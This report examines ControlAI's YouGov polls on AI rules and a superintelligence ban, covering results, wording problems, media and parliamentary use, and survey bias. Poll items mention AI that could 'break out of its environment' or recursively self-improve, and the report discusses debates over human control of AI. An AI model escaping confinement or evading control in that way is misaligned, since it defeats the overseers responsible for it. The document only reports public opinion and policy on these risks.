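# ControlAI's opinion polls on AI risk and banning superintelligence

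## What polls has ControlAI commissioned, and what did they ask and find?

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States for binding limits on the most powerful AI. Andrea Miotti is its founder and chief executive. ControlAI's main demand is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Its *About Us* argues for the ban on the grounds that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so anyone who built it would risk human extinction.

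ControlAI drafts bills, briefs legislators, makes videos and organises public campaigns. In Britain it is a company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for non-profits. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt organisation that may lobby. It told the German Bundestag's lobby register that it was funded mainly by donations from February to December 2025. It has commissioned opinion polls since October 2023, when it first paid the polling company YouGov to ask the British public about rules for AI.

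### How a commissioned poll works

The client for a commissioned poll pays for it, chooses the subject and usually helps write the questions, while the pollster finds the respondents, collects the answers and does the statistics. For example, YouGov consulted its client, the software company Salesforce, when it designed the questionnaire for *C-suite perspectives on Generative AI (Australia)* (2024), a survey of 288 executives. ControlAI does not explain in its summaries of its own polls how it and YouGov divided the drafting.

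YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer online surveys for small rewards. It picks panel members in proportions that roughly match the population, then corrects the remaining imbalances by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. For example, if people under 25 make up 10% of adults but only 8% of respondents, each of them counts as 1.25 people. In Britain, YouGov weights by several traits at once, including age, sex, region, education and past vote.

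YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, which requires member companies to publish full tables once a client has made results public, including the client's name and the exact wording of the questions. ControlAI's summary of its first poll, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), links to the full results. The group's summaries paraphrase most of the questions and often leave out how many people disagreed or did not know.

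### The three rounds of fieldwork

YouGov ran all of ControlAI's published polls online and weighted each national sample to represent adults aged 18 and over.

| Fieldwork | Country | Adults in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 18–19 October 2023 | United Kingdom | 2,086 |
| 21–28 November 2023 | France | 1,095 |
| | Germany | 1,136 |
| | Italy | 1,052 |
| | Spain | 1,110 |
| 16–17 January 2025 | United Kingdom | 2,344 |

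There is no record of a ControlAI poll in the United States, although ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list maintained by the campaign group PauseAI, includes American questions nearly identical to ControlAI's, but they come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a separate organisation.

### Britain, October 2023

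The first poll asked about harms that AI was already causing, such as deepfakes (synthetic images, recordings or videos of real people), and about AI that did not yet exist. ControlAI reports majority support for every rule that YouGov put to respondents. The table shows the main results, including the share opposed where ControlAI's summary gives it.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
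| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Hold tech companies liable for harms from their technology | 79% | not in summary | – |
| Set up a global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% | not in summary | – |
| Regulate the creation of AI models, as opposed to their deployment | 71% | 9% | 20% |
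| Limit AI models that people do not currently understand | 69% | 11% | 20% |
| Ban "smarter-than-human" AI by international treaty | 60% | not in summary | – |
| Prevent AI outright from acquiring superhuman capabilities | 60% | not in summary | – |
| Slow down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% | 19% |

The summary gives the share of people who answered "don't know" for only two of these questions. It was 18% on registering training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and 20% on regulating the creation of models. The remainders for the other questions are 100% minus the reported shares, so they may include people who chose a neutral answer.

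The summary does not include opposition figures for the two questions about stopping superhuman AI altogether, so the 40% who did not express support for each could be mostly opponents or mostly people without a view. Those are very different political situations. The most similar question with a reported split was about slowing AI down, which 24% opposed, by far the largest opposition in the summary.

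Support was 74% for preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman ability and 60% for preventing it from reaching that level at all. This is consistent with many people wanting caution and fewer wanting a permanent ban. The result on slowing down fits less well, because slowing the growth of AI capabilities is a milder measure than banning a whole class of AI, yet it drew slightly less support than the treaty. The most likely explanation is that people reacted to the technology described as much as to the strictness of the rule. "Smarter-than-human" AI sounds alarming, whereas "AI capabilities" could include a better medical scanner.

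ControlAI emphasized the answers on training runs and model creation because most people took a side on these two rather technical questions instead of choosing "don't know". This probably doesn't prove much. Few members of the public had reason to know what a training run was in October 2023, and someone who had never heard of training runs could still approve of making companies register them.

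Among respondents, 69% thought government should be able to regulate the most advanced current AI, 70% thought it should have the power to prohibit the release of a model, and 72% thought policy should treat AI as a dangerous and powerful technology.

The differences between parties were small. Among all respondents, 66% considered AI an important issue for public policy, as did 63% of Conservative voters and 73% of Labour voters. Support for preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman ability was above 70% among Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters, and among both Remain and Leave voters in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Remain voters were more likely than Leave voters to support the global watchdog (85% to 81%), but less likely to support the treaty (60% to 69%).

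The treaty was backed by 60% of Remain voters, 69% of Leave voters and 60% of the whole sample, so support must have been below 60% among people who had voted for neither side, either because they stayed at home or because they were too young. The watchdog figures follow the same pattern. ControlAI did not remark on this. Its summary uses "voters" and "the British electorate" throughout, but the sample represented all adults, and those who do not vote seem to have been the least enthusiastic. It is not clear from the summary whether they were more hostile or only less sure.

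The summary also uses terms inconsistently. Its opening lines describe one of the two 60% results as support for preventing "superintelligent AI", but further down it describes the same result as support for preventing AI from acquiring "superhuman capabilities". It calls the treaty a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI in one place and on superintelligent AI in another. These terms differ, because a system slightly better than people at most tasks would be smarter than human but well short of superintelligence. The summary puts "smarter-than-human" in quotation marks, so that is probably the phrase respondents saw.

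### France, Germany, Italy and Spain, November 2023

A month later, YouGov asked adults in the EU's four largest countries a different set of questions. The EU was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, and the talks had stalled over foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023), published during the talks, reported that France, with support from Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for these models. ControlAI wanted the Act to keep the rules, and its questions addressed the dispute directly.

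According to ControlAI's *Polling Shows Europeans Want Legal Requirements for AI Development* (2023), more than two thirds of respondents in each country, including 78% in Spain, agreed that anyone who builds a foundation model should have to demonstrate its safety under the Act. More than two thirds in each country, including 76% in Spain, also wanted governments to be able to disable powerful AI systems that become dangerous. Support for making companies register large training runs ranged from 63% in France to 68% in Germany, compared with 74% in Britain.

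Over 80% of respondents in each country thought the Act should hold the creators of AI models "either wholly or partially responsible" for harm. No more than 6% in any country would have held the companies that distribute the models wholly responsible. The 80% includes people who would split responsibility between creators and distributors, and ControlAI's summary does not give a separate figure for them. Davies described the result more simply, as a wish to make creators liable instead of the smaller businesses and users further down the chain. The article also gave the sample as 1,000 people, which is roughly the number in each country; the four samples totalled 4,393.

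The deepfake question is the only one for which ControlAI compared the UK with continental Europe and included the share opposed. ControlAI's *Poll Results* reports support for a ban on non-consensual deepfakes from 86% in the UK (5% against), 82% in Spain (11% against), 77% in France (10% against) and 74% in Italy (12% against), and gives no German figure. Few policy questions in these countries produce such wide margins. ControlAI concluded that the law should cover the technology behind deepfakes as well as the people who make them. That conclusion goes further than the poll results, since a person can want a ban on fake pornography without having a view on whether the developer of the underlying model should be held responsible.

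Over 60% of respondents in each of the four countries did not trust the CEOs of technology companies to act in the public interest on AI. Trust was highest in Italy, at 28%, and lowest in France, at 19%, where 70% expressed distrust. In October, trust in Britain was even lower, at 12%. ControlAI's summaries sometimes describe these percentages as trust in technology CEOs, and sometimes as trust in technology companies or AI companies. The question seems to have been about the CEOs, and people may well trust a company more than its CEO.

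Neither summary of the European poll contains a result on banning "smarter-than-human" AI, so the only available results from ControlAI's polls on public support for such a ban come from Britain.

### Britain, January 2025

By its third round of polling, ControlAI had turned from deepfakes and the AI Act to superintelligence. In Britain, it has focused since November 2024 on briefing members of parliament about the risk of extinction. The new poll asked about the kind of law it was proposing to them, and appeared in February 2025 alongside a statement from 16 lawmakers calling for such a law.

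Several questions involved the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and that the government renamed the AI Security Institute in the month of publication. The institute could examine models before their release, but it had no authority to make a company change one or hold it back. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to put the institute on a legal footing. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the following levels of support:

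| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced AI models by AISI | 82% |
| Legal accountability of companies for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Giving AISI the powers of a regulator | 74% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
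| A licensing regime | 71% |
| Prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve | 63% |
| Prohibiting AI that could become "smarter-than-human" | 60% |

"A safety regime" in the top line could mean almost anything. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), the *TIME* article that first made the poll public, described the same 87% as support for a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. That description is much more demanding if taken literally, and Miotti himself told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems until people know how to prove them safe. But respondents could equally have had in mind the kind of checks that a new car or medicine goes through.

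Support varies by 27 points across the table. Familiar kinds of oversight, such as testing and liability, come first. Outright prohibitions mostly come last, though support for them varies a good deal. Three quarters of respondents would forbid AI that can "break out of its environment", meaning get beyond the computer system in which its developers have confined it. Support was 12 points lower for prohibiting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the added capability to improve itself again. Breaking out sounds like an accident, while self-improvement sounds more like a technical achievement, although many researchers regard it as one of the more dangerous things an AI system could do.

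Of the British adults polled, 87% backed the safety requirement for AI developers and 60% backed the ban on "smarter-than-human" AI, the measure for which ControlAI campaigns hardest. At least 27% must therefore have supported the requirement but not the ban. The share could be larger, because some people may have backed the ban but not the requirement.

The 2025 summary doesn't report how many respondents were opposed or answered "don't know". As in 2023, it is therefore unclear how many of the 40% who didn't support the ban opposed it and how many didn't know. ControlAI also says respondents "consistently and decisively" preferred a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current "unregulated approach", but it gives no percentage. If the question used those words to describe the two options, the wording gave people a reason to choose the framework.

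### The two British polls side by side

Fifteen months separate the British polls, and on four subjects they come close enough to invite comparison.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banning "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% (by international treaty) | 60% (by prohibiting its development) |
| Stopping AI from quickly becoming superhuman | 74% | 73% |
| Making companies answer for harm from AI | 79% | 82% |
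| Trusting technology CEOs to act in the public interest on AI | 12% | 9% |

The second row is the best match, since both summaries describe a measure against rapid development, though the earlier one refers to "superhuman abilities" and the later one to "superintelligence". A one-point change is too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an American poll of 1,122 people, had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.9 points, and ControlAI's British samples were only about twice as large.

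The matching 60% figures in the first row are weaker evidence of stable support than they appear, because the 2023 question was about a treaty and the 2025 question was about a ban in Britain. A treaty would also bind other countries, so someone who worries about falling behind China might accept a treaty but reject a ban at home, while someone who distrusts international bodies might do the reverse. These two effects could have cancelled out. The 2025 figure may be better compared with the other 60% from 2023, which was for a public policy of preventing superhuman AI outright and involved no treaty. Neither comparison shows that support for a ban rose or collapsed, but two polls with different questions cannot detect smaller changes.

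Trust in technology CEOs was very low in both 2023 and 2025. It fell by three points between the polls, which is about the most that chance alone would normally produce between two such samples. The wording may also have changed. The 2023 question was about decisions in the public interest about AI, while Perrigo describes the 2025 question as being about how CEOs act when they discuss AI regulation, where people might expect more self-interest. The 2023 summary describes the 12% as people with "much or little trust", but this must be a slip, since it also reports that 78% of Conservative voters, 81% of Labour voters and 83% of Liberal Democrat voters had little or no trust.

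Other pairs of questions differ too much to compare. The global watchdog of 2023 (78%) is an international body, while the stronger AISI of 2025 (74%) is a national one. Registering training runs (74%) and monitoring computing clusters (76%) would both help a government learn who is building powerful AI, but registration puts a duty on developers, while monitoring tracks hardware. The 2025 summary gives no figure for deepfakes or for slowing AI down in general, which was the only broad proposal on which ControlAI had reported substantial opposition.

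ControlAI bases its case for a ban on the risk of human extinction, and its commentary on the deepfake results mentions AI executives who concede that the technology could kill everyone. But its summaries of the British and continental polls report no results on extinction, and no question about whether respondents believed AI could cause it or how likely they thought it was. People could back the ban on "smarter-than-human" AI because they feared extinction, feared for their jobs or generally disliked the companies involved, and the 60% figure does not separate these reasons.

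## How have campaigners and politicians used the results?

ControlAI published its first poll in October 2023, about a week before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. The *i* newspaper covered the results. ControlAI was then campaigning in London for strict limits on scaling up AI models and for an international safety body, and it could use the figures to argue that the public wanted more than the summit was likely to deliver.

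Other campaigners soon repeated the results. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), a group that was putting up a few billboards in London before the summit, mistakenly told its supporters in a newsletter that 74% of the British public considered it crucial to prevent AI "from exceeding human capabilities". In the poll, 74% supported preventing AI from *quickly* becoming superhuman, and only 60% supported preventing it altogether. The newsletter also called public support "growing", although ControlAI had polled only once, and one of its headlines called the proposed treaty ban a "moratorium", which usually means a temporary halt. Its readers already agreed with the campaign, so the mistakes probably did little harm.

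ControlAI used the deepfake figures in its next campaign, which called for a ban on making and sharing deepfakes. The campaign page describes support as strong "in every country surveyed" and lists Britain, France, Italy and Spain, but not Germany, where YouGov had also polled. It also says that 77% of Americans support regulating deepfake technology, a figure that apparently comes from someone else's poll and concerns a milder measure than a ban. The campaign would make model developers liable for deepfakes, along with the companies that host the models or supply the computing power. ControlAI's European poll had found wide support for holding developers at least partly responsible for harm, but that doesn't show support for holding suppliers of computing power liable.

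### The Paris summit and Labour's promise

ControlAI gave its second British poll exclusively to *TIME*, where Perrigo reported the results on 6 February 2025, a few days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for another AI summit. With the poll, ControlAI released a statement signed by 16 lawmakers from both major parties. They praised specialised AI for its contribution to science and medicine, warned that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

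Labour had made the promise during the 2024 election campaign. It had since delayed its AI bill several times while trying to revive the economy, and in January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had talked of AI being "mainlined into the veins" of the nation. Miotti told Perrigo that ministers seemed to be "sidelining their promises" for growth, and that the public wanted those promises kept.

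This argument works well for the proposal to turn AISI into a regulator, since Labour had promised to put the institute on a legal footing and 74% of respondents supported giving it a regulator's powers. It works less well for the ban on "smarter-than-human" AI. Labour never promised one, so the 60% who backed it wanted the government to go further than its manifesto. In their statement, the lawmakers also asked only for binding regulation, so later counts of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament may include politicians who signed it without wanting a ban.

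Many people in the industry blame the EU's AI Act for holding back European technology companies. To reassure ministers who worried about growth, Miotti proposed "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" that would cover only the most powerful models. An MP could then support the campaign and still favour AI in hospitals and laboratories. The proposal would still have a large effect on the leading AI companies, since several of them were openly trying to build the systems it would forbid.

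He added that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them". ControlAI has not reported a poll question about this, though it may well be true.

### How the claims changed as they travelled

ControlAI's summary of the 2025 poll opens with the finding that Britons "overwhelmingly favor halting the quick development of superintelligence (73%)". Someone who would be happy to see superintelligence built slowly could also oppose its quick development, so the figure doesn't measure support for stopping it altogether, though a hurried reader will take it that way. Support for prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI was 13 points lower. In the same sentence, ControlAI writes that people favoured this halt "particularly through" giving AISI the powers of a regulator. This combines the answers to two separate proposals, and the percentages don't show whether respondents saw one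 as a means to the other.

The summary ends by calling the results a "public mandate". In British politics, a mandate normally means the authority a government gets by winning an election on a stated programme. Labour arguably had such a mandate for binding AI rules. A survey can show that a policy is popular, but its respondents are not choosing a government or deciding what Parliament should do first.

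Perrigo described the 60% as favouring "outlawing" the development of "smarter-than-human" models, which sounds stronger than ControlAI's "prohibiting" but means the same thing. The article opens with the claim that the vast majority of Britons are worried about the safety of new AI systems, and it attributes the results to "growing public anxieties". ControlAI's summary likewise mentions "growing concerns about AI safety and governance", but its percentages measure only support for rules. People can support safety rules without being afraid, as with lift inspections. ControlAI's two British polls don't show anxiety growing either, since support for the most comparable measures barely changed between them.

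*TIME* gave the article two headlines. The one on the page was a fairly cautious line about the public wanting stricter rules than the government, but the one for search engines and social media was "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI". Other sites followed the second. Slashdot's headline, "Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows", was accurate, but the site's summary credited the survey to YouGov and did not mention that a campaign group had paid for it.

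BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI*, an opinion piece on a technology news site, said that the "vast majority" of Britons wanted tougher regulation, including a ban. It gave the correct figure for the ban, 60%, a few paragraphs later. As in the 2023 newsletter, the writer attributed the support for a milder policy to a stricter one. Within days, the ban had become the measure that people knew about, although it was the least popular one in ControlAI's 2025 summary.

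### In Parliament

The press and other campaigners cited the polls. Examples of politicians citing them are harder to find, even in debates that ControlAI helped bring about.

ControlAI staff were in the public gallery when MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, but no backbencher mentioned ControlAI's poll figures before the front benches replied, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the government that it must respond to "the public demand for regulation", the argument that ControlAI had commissioned its polls to support. She instead cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, cited American support for a Californian AI bill.

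The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence the following month, and no speaker in either cited a poll of the public. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the debate of 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He cited the head of MI5, Nobel laureates and the chief executives of AI companies. Baroness Ritchie of Labour thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, also of Labour, thanked ControlAI and asked the government to pursue an international moratorium. In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger quoted a survey of AI researchers about the risk of extinction (Hansard, 2026).

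Lord Clement-Jones came closest to citing the polls when he listed ControlAI's proposals: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, safety demonstrations before release, and licences for advanced AI. YouGov had tested nearly the same list in January 2025 and found majority support for every item. Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign, but he did not mention public opinion. Peers do not stand for election, so they may find scientists more persuasive than voters on this subject.

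ControlAI's support among politicians grew quickly after the 2025 poll. The number of signatories rose from the original 16 to more than 100 by December. That month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel argued for an AI bill in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He proposed AISI as the regulator, another idea the poll had tested. By May 2026 there were 125 signatories, including 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

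The poll may have helped, but ControlAI's staff also held more than 160 meetings with politicians, which are a more direct explanation. Staff may have quoted the polls in those meetings, but the meetings were private. The order of events alone does not show that the figures persuaded anyone.

### The 2026 letter and Sobel's bill

In 2026 ControlAI moved from collecting signatures to drafting laws. It first worked with Sobel on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment would give ministers a last-resort power to order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, and reports that more than ten MPs supported it.

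Sobel then introduced a bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbencher to make a short speech in favour of a new law. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote, aims at "the effective prevention of the development of artificial superintelligence systems within the United Kingdom". It would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and give the government powers to monitor and restrict the technology's precursors.

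The bill differs considerably from the ban that YouGov asked about. Out-Law's legal news report *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition based on danger, which covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get round human authorities. A system could be smarter than people at most tasks and fall outside that definition. Respondents who wanted to ban "smarter-than-human" AI might therefore find the bill too weak, while others who rejected that ban might accept one limited to systems that could defy the state. The 60% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would support the bill, and Sobel did not present it as one in the passages of his speech that Out-Law quotes. He argued from sovereignty and national security, and warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

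More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, three days later. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The letter is a better measure of parliamentary support for a ban than the 2025 statement, which had more signatories, because the letter explicitly asked for a ban.

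The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Backbench bills rarely become law without government support, so this one had little chance. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind other backbench bills on Fridays, and many never reach a debate.

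Burnham's language has since moved closer to the campaign's. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also wants a G20 deal in 2027, which resembles the letter's second request. But his principle would not ban superintelligence, because a company could still build it if it could keep the system under control.

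Burnham also had more immediate reasons to speak out. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and that he saw evidence of AI assistance in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

### Would a national ban be futile?

The most common objection to the ban appeared as soon as the 2025 poll was published. BGR's writer was content with a law requiring proof of safety, but saw no point in banning superintelligence in Britain "when the rest of the world will develop it". He expected the major powers to fund secret projects even if they agreed to a ban, and thought a country that overregulated AI would be "shooting itself in the foot".

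Lord Markham, a Conservative, made a sharper version of this argument in the Lords on 29 January 2026. He argued that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and large installations that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide and that whoever built it first would probably win everything, so a one-sided moratorium would let the least scrupulous win. Other speakers doubted that even a shared moratorium was achievable. Baroness Neville-Jones considered one highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable.

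Campaigners reply that they have never wanted Britain to act alone. Sobel's bill would oblige the government to seek a global ban. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne argues that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in equally turbulent times. As for secrecy, Lord Goldsmith had argued in the earlier Lords debate that advanced AI depends on scarce chip-making machines and massive data centres, which governments could monitor.

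Much of the disagreement is about whether the winner of the race to superintelligence could control it. Browne believes that nobody could, so no state has an interest in building it and all have a reason to sign a treaty. Markham assumes the winner could use it, and a government that agrees has a strong motive to cheat. Precedents such as the ban on chemical weapons are of limited help here, because few countries expected those weapons to give them dominance over all others.

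The United States' position matters most because many leading developers are American. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence there, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

ControlAI's polls found majorities for a treaty, which campaigners say is their ultimate goal, and for a ban in Britain. But ControlAI has not reported how many people would still want the British ban if other countries refused to join.

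## Could the design of the polls have raised the support they found?

Even an honestly run poll can overstate support for a policy, because respondents may agree out of politeness, misread an unfamiliar term, or give an opinion they formed on the spot. There appears to be no published critique of ControlAI's polling methods, so the reasons to doubt its figures come from general research about surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews much of that research for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

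### The client's choices

ControlAI wanted strict rules, chose the subject of the polls and decided which answers to publicise. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a sponsor may pick out convenient results, and that question writers can easily introduce bias by accident. They cite studies on the effects of funding, mainly from medicine, where industry-funded research tends to favour industry, but they give no equivalent measurement for opinion polls.

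The closest evidence on AI comes from AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a short review of about 28 surveys. AIPI, which campaigns for caution, ran a poll with YouGov in which 49% of Americans supported a legally enforced pause in advanced AI research. In a poll under YouGov's name alone, 58% supported a six-month pause on some AI development. AIPI's figure was lower, perhaps because its poll asked about a stricter pause.

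In a poll by the campaign group AIPI, 72% wanted to slow down AI development, compared with 33% in a poll by the research firm Public First. But another 39% of Public First's respondents chose to continue at about the same pace, an answer that does not appear in AIPI's reported results. The list of answers probably affected the results more than who paid for the poll, although a client often has a say in that list too. ControlAI's question about slowing AI down found 57% support in 2023, and support might have been lower if the question had offered a "same pace" option.

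YouGov has a reputation to protect among clients who need neutral figures, and industry rules limit what a client can hide. In 2015 the British Polling Council agreed to admit only operationally independent organisations that poll for more than one client, so a campaign group cannot join and vouch for its own surveys.

The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires a pollster to post its tables, or supply them on request, within two working days of the client's release. The tables must list the questions in the order the pollster asked them, with every possible answer. A client may keep other findings private unless they relate to the topics it has publicised, and the pollster must release any that cast doubt on the published findings. If YouGov had asked two versions of the ban question and found only 40% support with one of them, it would have had to release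 both results.

These rules cover only disclosure. The British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* explains that the council does not rule on wording or sampling, and that it forbids members to present membership as a mark of quality. A pollster could ask a badly leading question and comply fully by publishing it. The rules also cannot make a client ask a question it would rather avoid, such as whether people would accept slower medical research in return for a ban. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted the council to take "a more proactive role", according to UK Parliament's *Time for better oversight of polling and online political communications*, but the committee was mainly worried about election polls.

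The Market Research Society's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) is more demanding. It binds the society's members and accredited companies, which include many, but not all, of the council's pollsters. Those bound by it must take reasonable action to avoid leading respondents and to let people answer "don't know", and they must not lobby under the guise of research. They must check a client's publicity before it appears. If they learn that the client has misreported the findings, they must stop the client from using their name and publish the details that correct the record.

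What counts as "reasonable action" is largely a matter of judgement. A careful check of this kind should have caught ControlAI's 2023 statement that 12% of people had "much or little trust" in technology CEOs.

### Saying yes to a proposal without a price

Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement is put to them. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, and someone hurrying through a survey for a small reward may tick the positive answer every time. ControlAI's polls were susceptible to acquiescence because most questions seem to have presented a single measure and asked whether people supported it. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew study in which 4–7% of respondents from opt-in sources gave bogus answers that were systematically skewed towards the positive.

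If 7% of ControlAI's 2025 sample had given the positive answer to every question regardless of what it asked, removing them would lower support for the ban from 60% to 57% (53 of the remaining 93 in every 100 people). At most 9% could have answered this way, because only 9% of respondents said they trusted technology CEOs on AI, which was the positive answer to that question. Even if all 9% had answered blindly, 56% of the rest would still have backed the ban.

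That ceiling applies only to people who say yes to everything. Others may lean towards yes only when they are unsure, and ControlAI's results don't show how many did. Still, support in the same poll ranged from 60% to 87%, so most people were not agreeing at random.

The polls' omission of a ban's downsides is probably a bigger problem. A question about prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI makes people think of a danger, but not of the medicines such AI might discover or the rival country that might build it first. In the surveys that AI Impacts reviewed, Rethink Priorities gave respondents messages for and against a pause on AI research before asking their view, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. YouGov found 58% in support of a six-month pause and 23% opposed. The two surveys described the pause differently, so the seven-point gap in support is only a rough guide to the effect of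 counterarguments.

Taking another seven points off the 56% would leave 49% in favour of ControlAI's ban. This estimate is pessimistic, because the same unsure people may account for part of both corrections. A policy with 49% support can also have far more supporters than opponents, as the pause did. But corrections of this size could remove the majority for a ban, though not the majority for a safety regime, which had 87% support.

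Most Americans still favoured caution in 2023 when polls presented both sides. Data for Progress found that 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI down and 35% with one against. When Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, 75% chose unchecked development and 21% chose regulation that slows development. AI Impacts cautions that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas. Forced-choice questions, which AIPI used in 2026, test support more directly because respondents have to give something up.

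### What respondents had just read

Earlier questions can influence later answers. For example, Dreksler and colleagues note that a question about someone's own health can sway what they then say about health policy. People also try to stay consistent with their earlier answers, and they get tired and hurry towards the end of a long survey. The review gives no figures for these effects, which depend heavily on the questions.

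Several questions in ControlAI's polls could have raised the support found in later ones. In 2023 YouGov asked whether policy should treat AI as a dangerous and powerful technology, and 72% agreed. Someone who had just agreed would find it a little awkward to reject a treaty against "smarter-than-human" AI. The 2025 poll asked about AI that breaks out of its environment, which could have made the next proposal seem more urgent. ControlAI's summaries group the results by theme and do not give the order of the questions, but YouGov has to give it in its tables.

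The order of the questions can also lower support. After approving mandatory testing, licences and a stronger regulator, a respondent might decide that a ban was no longer necessary. The desire to be consistent can't have been overwhelming, since support for the ban was 13 points lower than support for halting the quick development of superintelligence. Pollsters can deal with order effects by shuffling the questions for each respondent, or by asking half the sample about the ban first and comparing the two halves. ControlAI does not report that YouGov did either.

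### What "smarter-than-human" meant to them

ControlAI's summaries don't define "smarter-than-human", and people differ widely over which systems the phrase covers. According to AI Impacts, 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents to three American surveys in 2023 said AI was already smarter than humans. In the Axios and Morning Consult survey, which found the 22%, another 16% thought humans and AI were equally smart, and 28% didn't know or had no opinion.

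Anyone in that 22% would take a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI to include the chatbots already on their phone. Chatbots improved a good deal between 2023 and January 2025, so the share may have been higher when YouGov asked Britons about prohibiting such AI. But some of the Americans may have been thinking about intelligence in the abstract, as AI Impacts points out, and a few people in any survey will agree with almost any statement.

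It is hard to know whether this confusion raised or lowered support. People who liked ChatGPT and believed the ban would cover it had a reason to oppose the ban, while people who pictured a hostile robot had a reason to support it. A definition would have made the 60% easier to interpret, but would not necessarily have lowered it.

Framing can greatly change how people answer questions about AI risk. Among the surveys that AI Impacts compared, one found a median estimate of 1% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while another, which used a different framing, found 15%. AI Impacts thought people's true estimate must be much lower than 15%, because they considered several other threats more serious.

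Opinions about rules are probably steadier than guesses at a number few people have thought about. But a fifteenfold difference suggests that many respondents had no settled belief.

### Whether they had an opinion at all

Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone makes up on the spot. Ipsos regularly includes an invented politician in its polls. Dreksler and colleagues recount that in 2022, 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about this person. A "don't know" option reduces the problem, but only 11% of the questions in their review's database of AI surveys had one.

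YouGov offered "don't know" as an answer in ControlAI's 2023 poll, an option most AI surveys lack. ControlAI gave a full breakdown for two questions, about training runs and the creation of models. In both, the shares for, against and "don't know" add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no neutral option.

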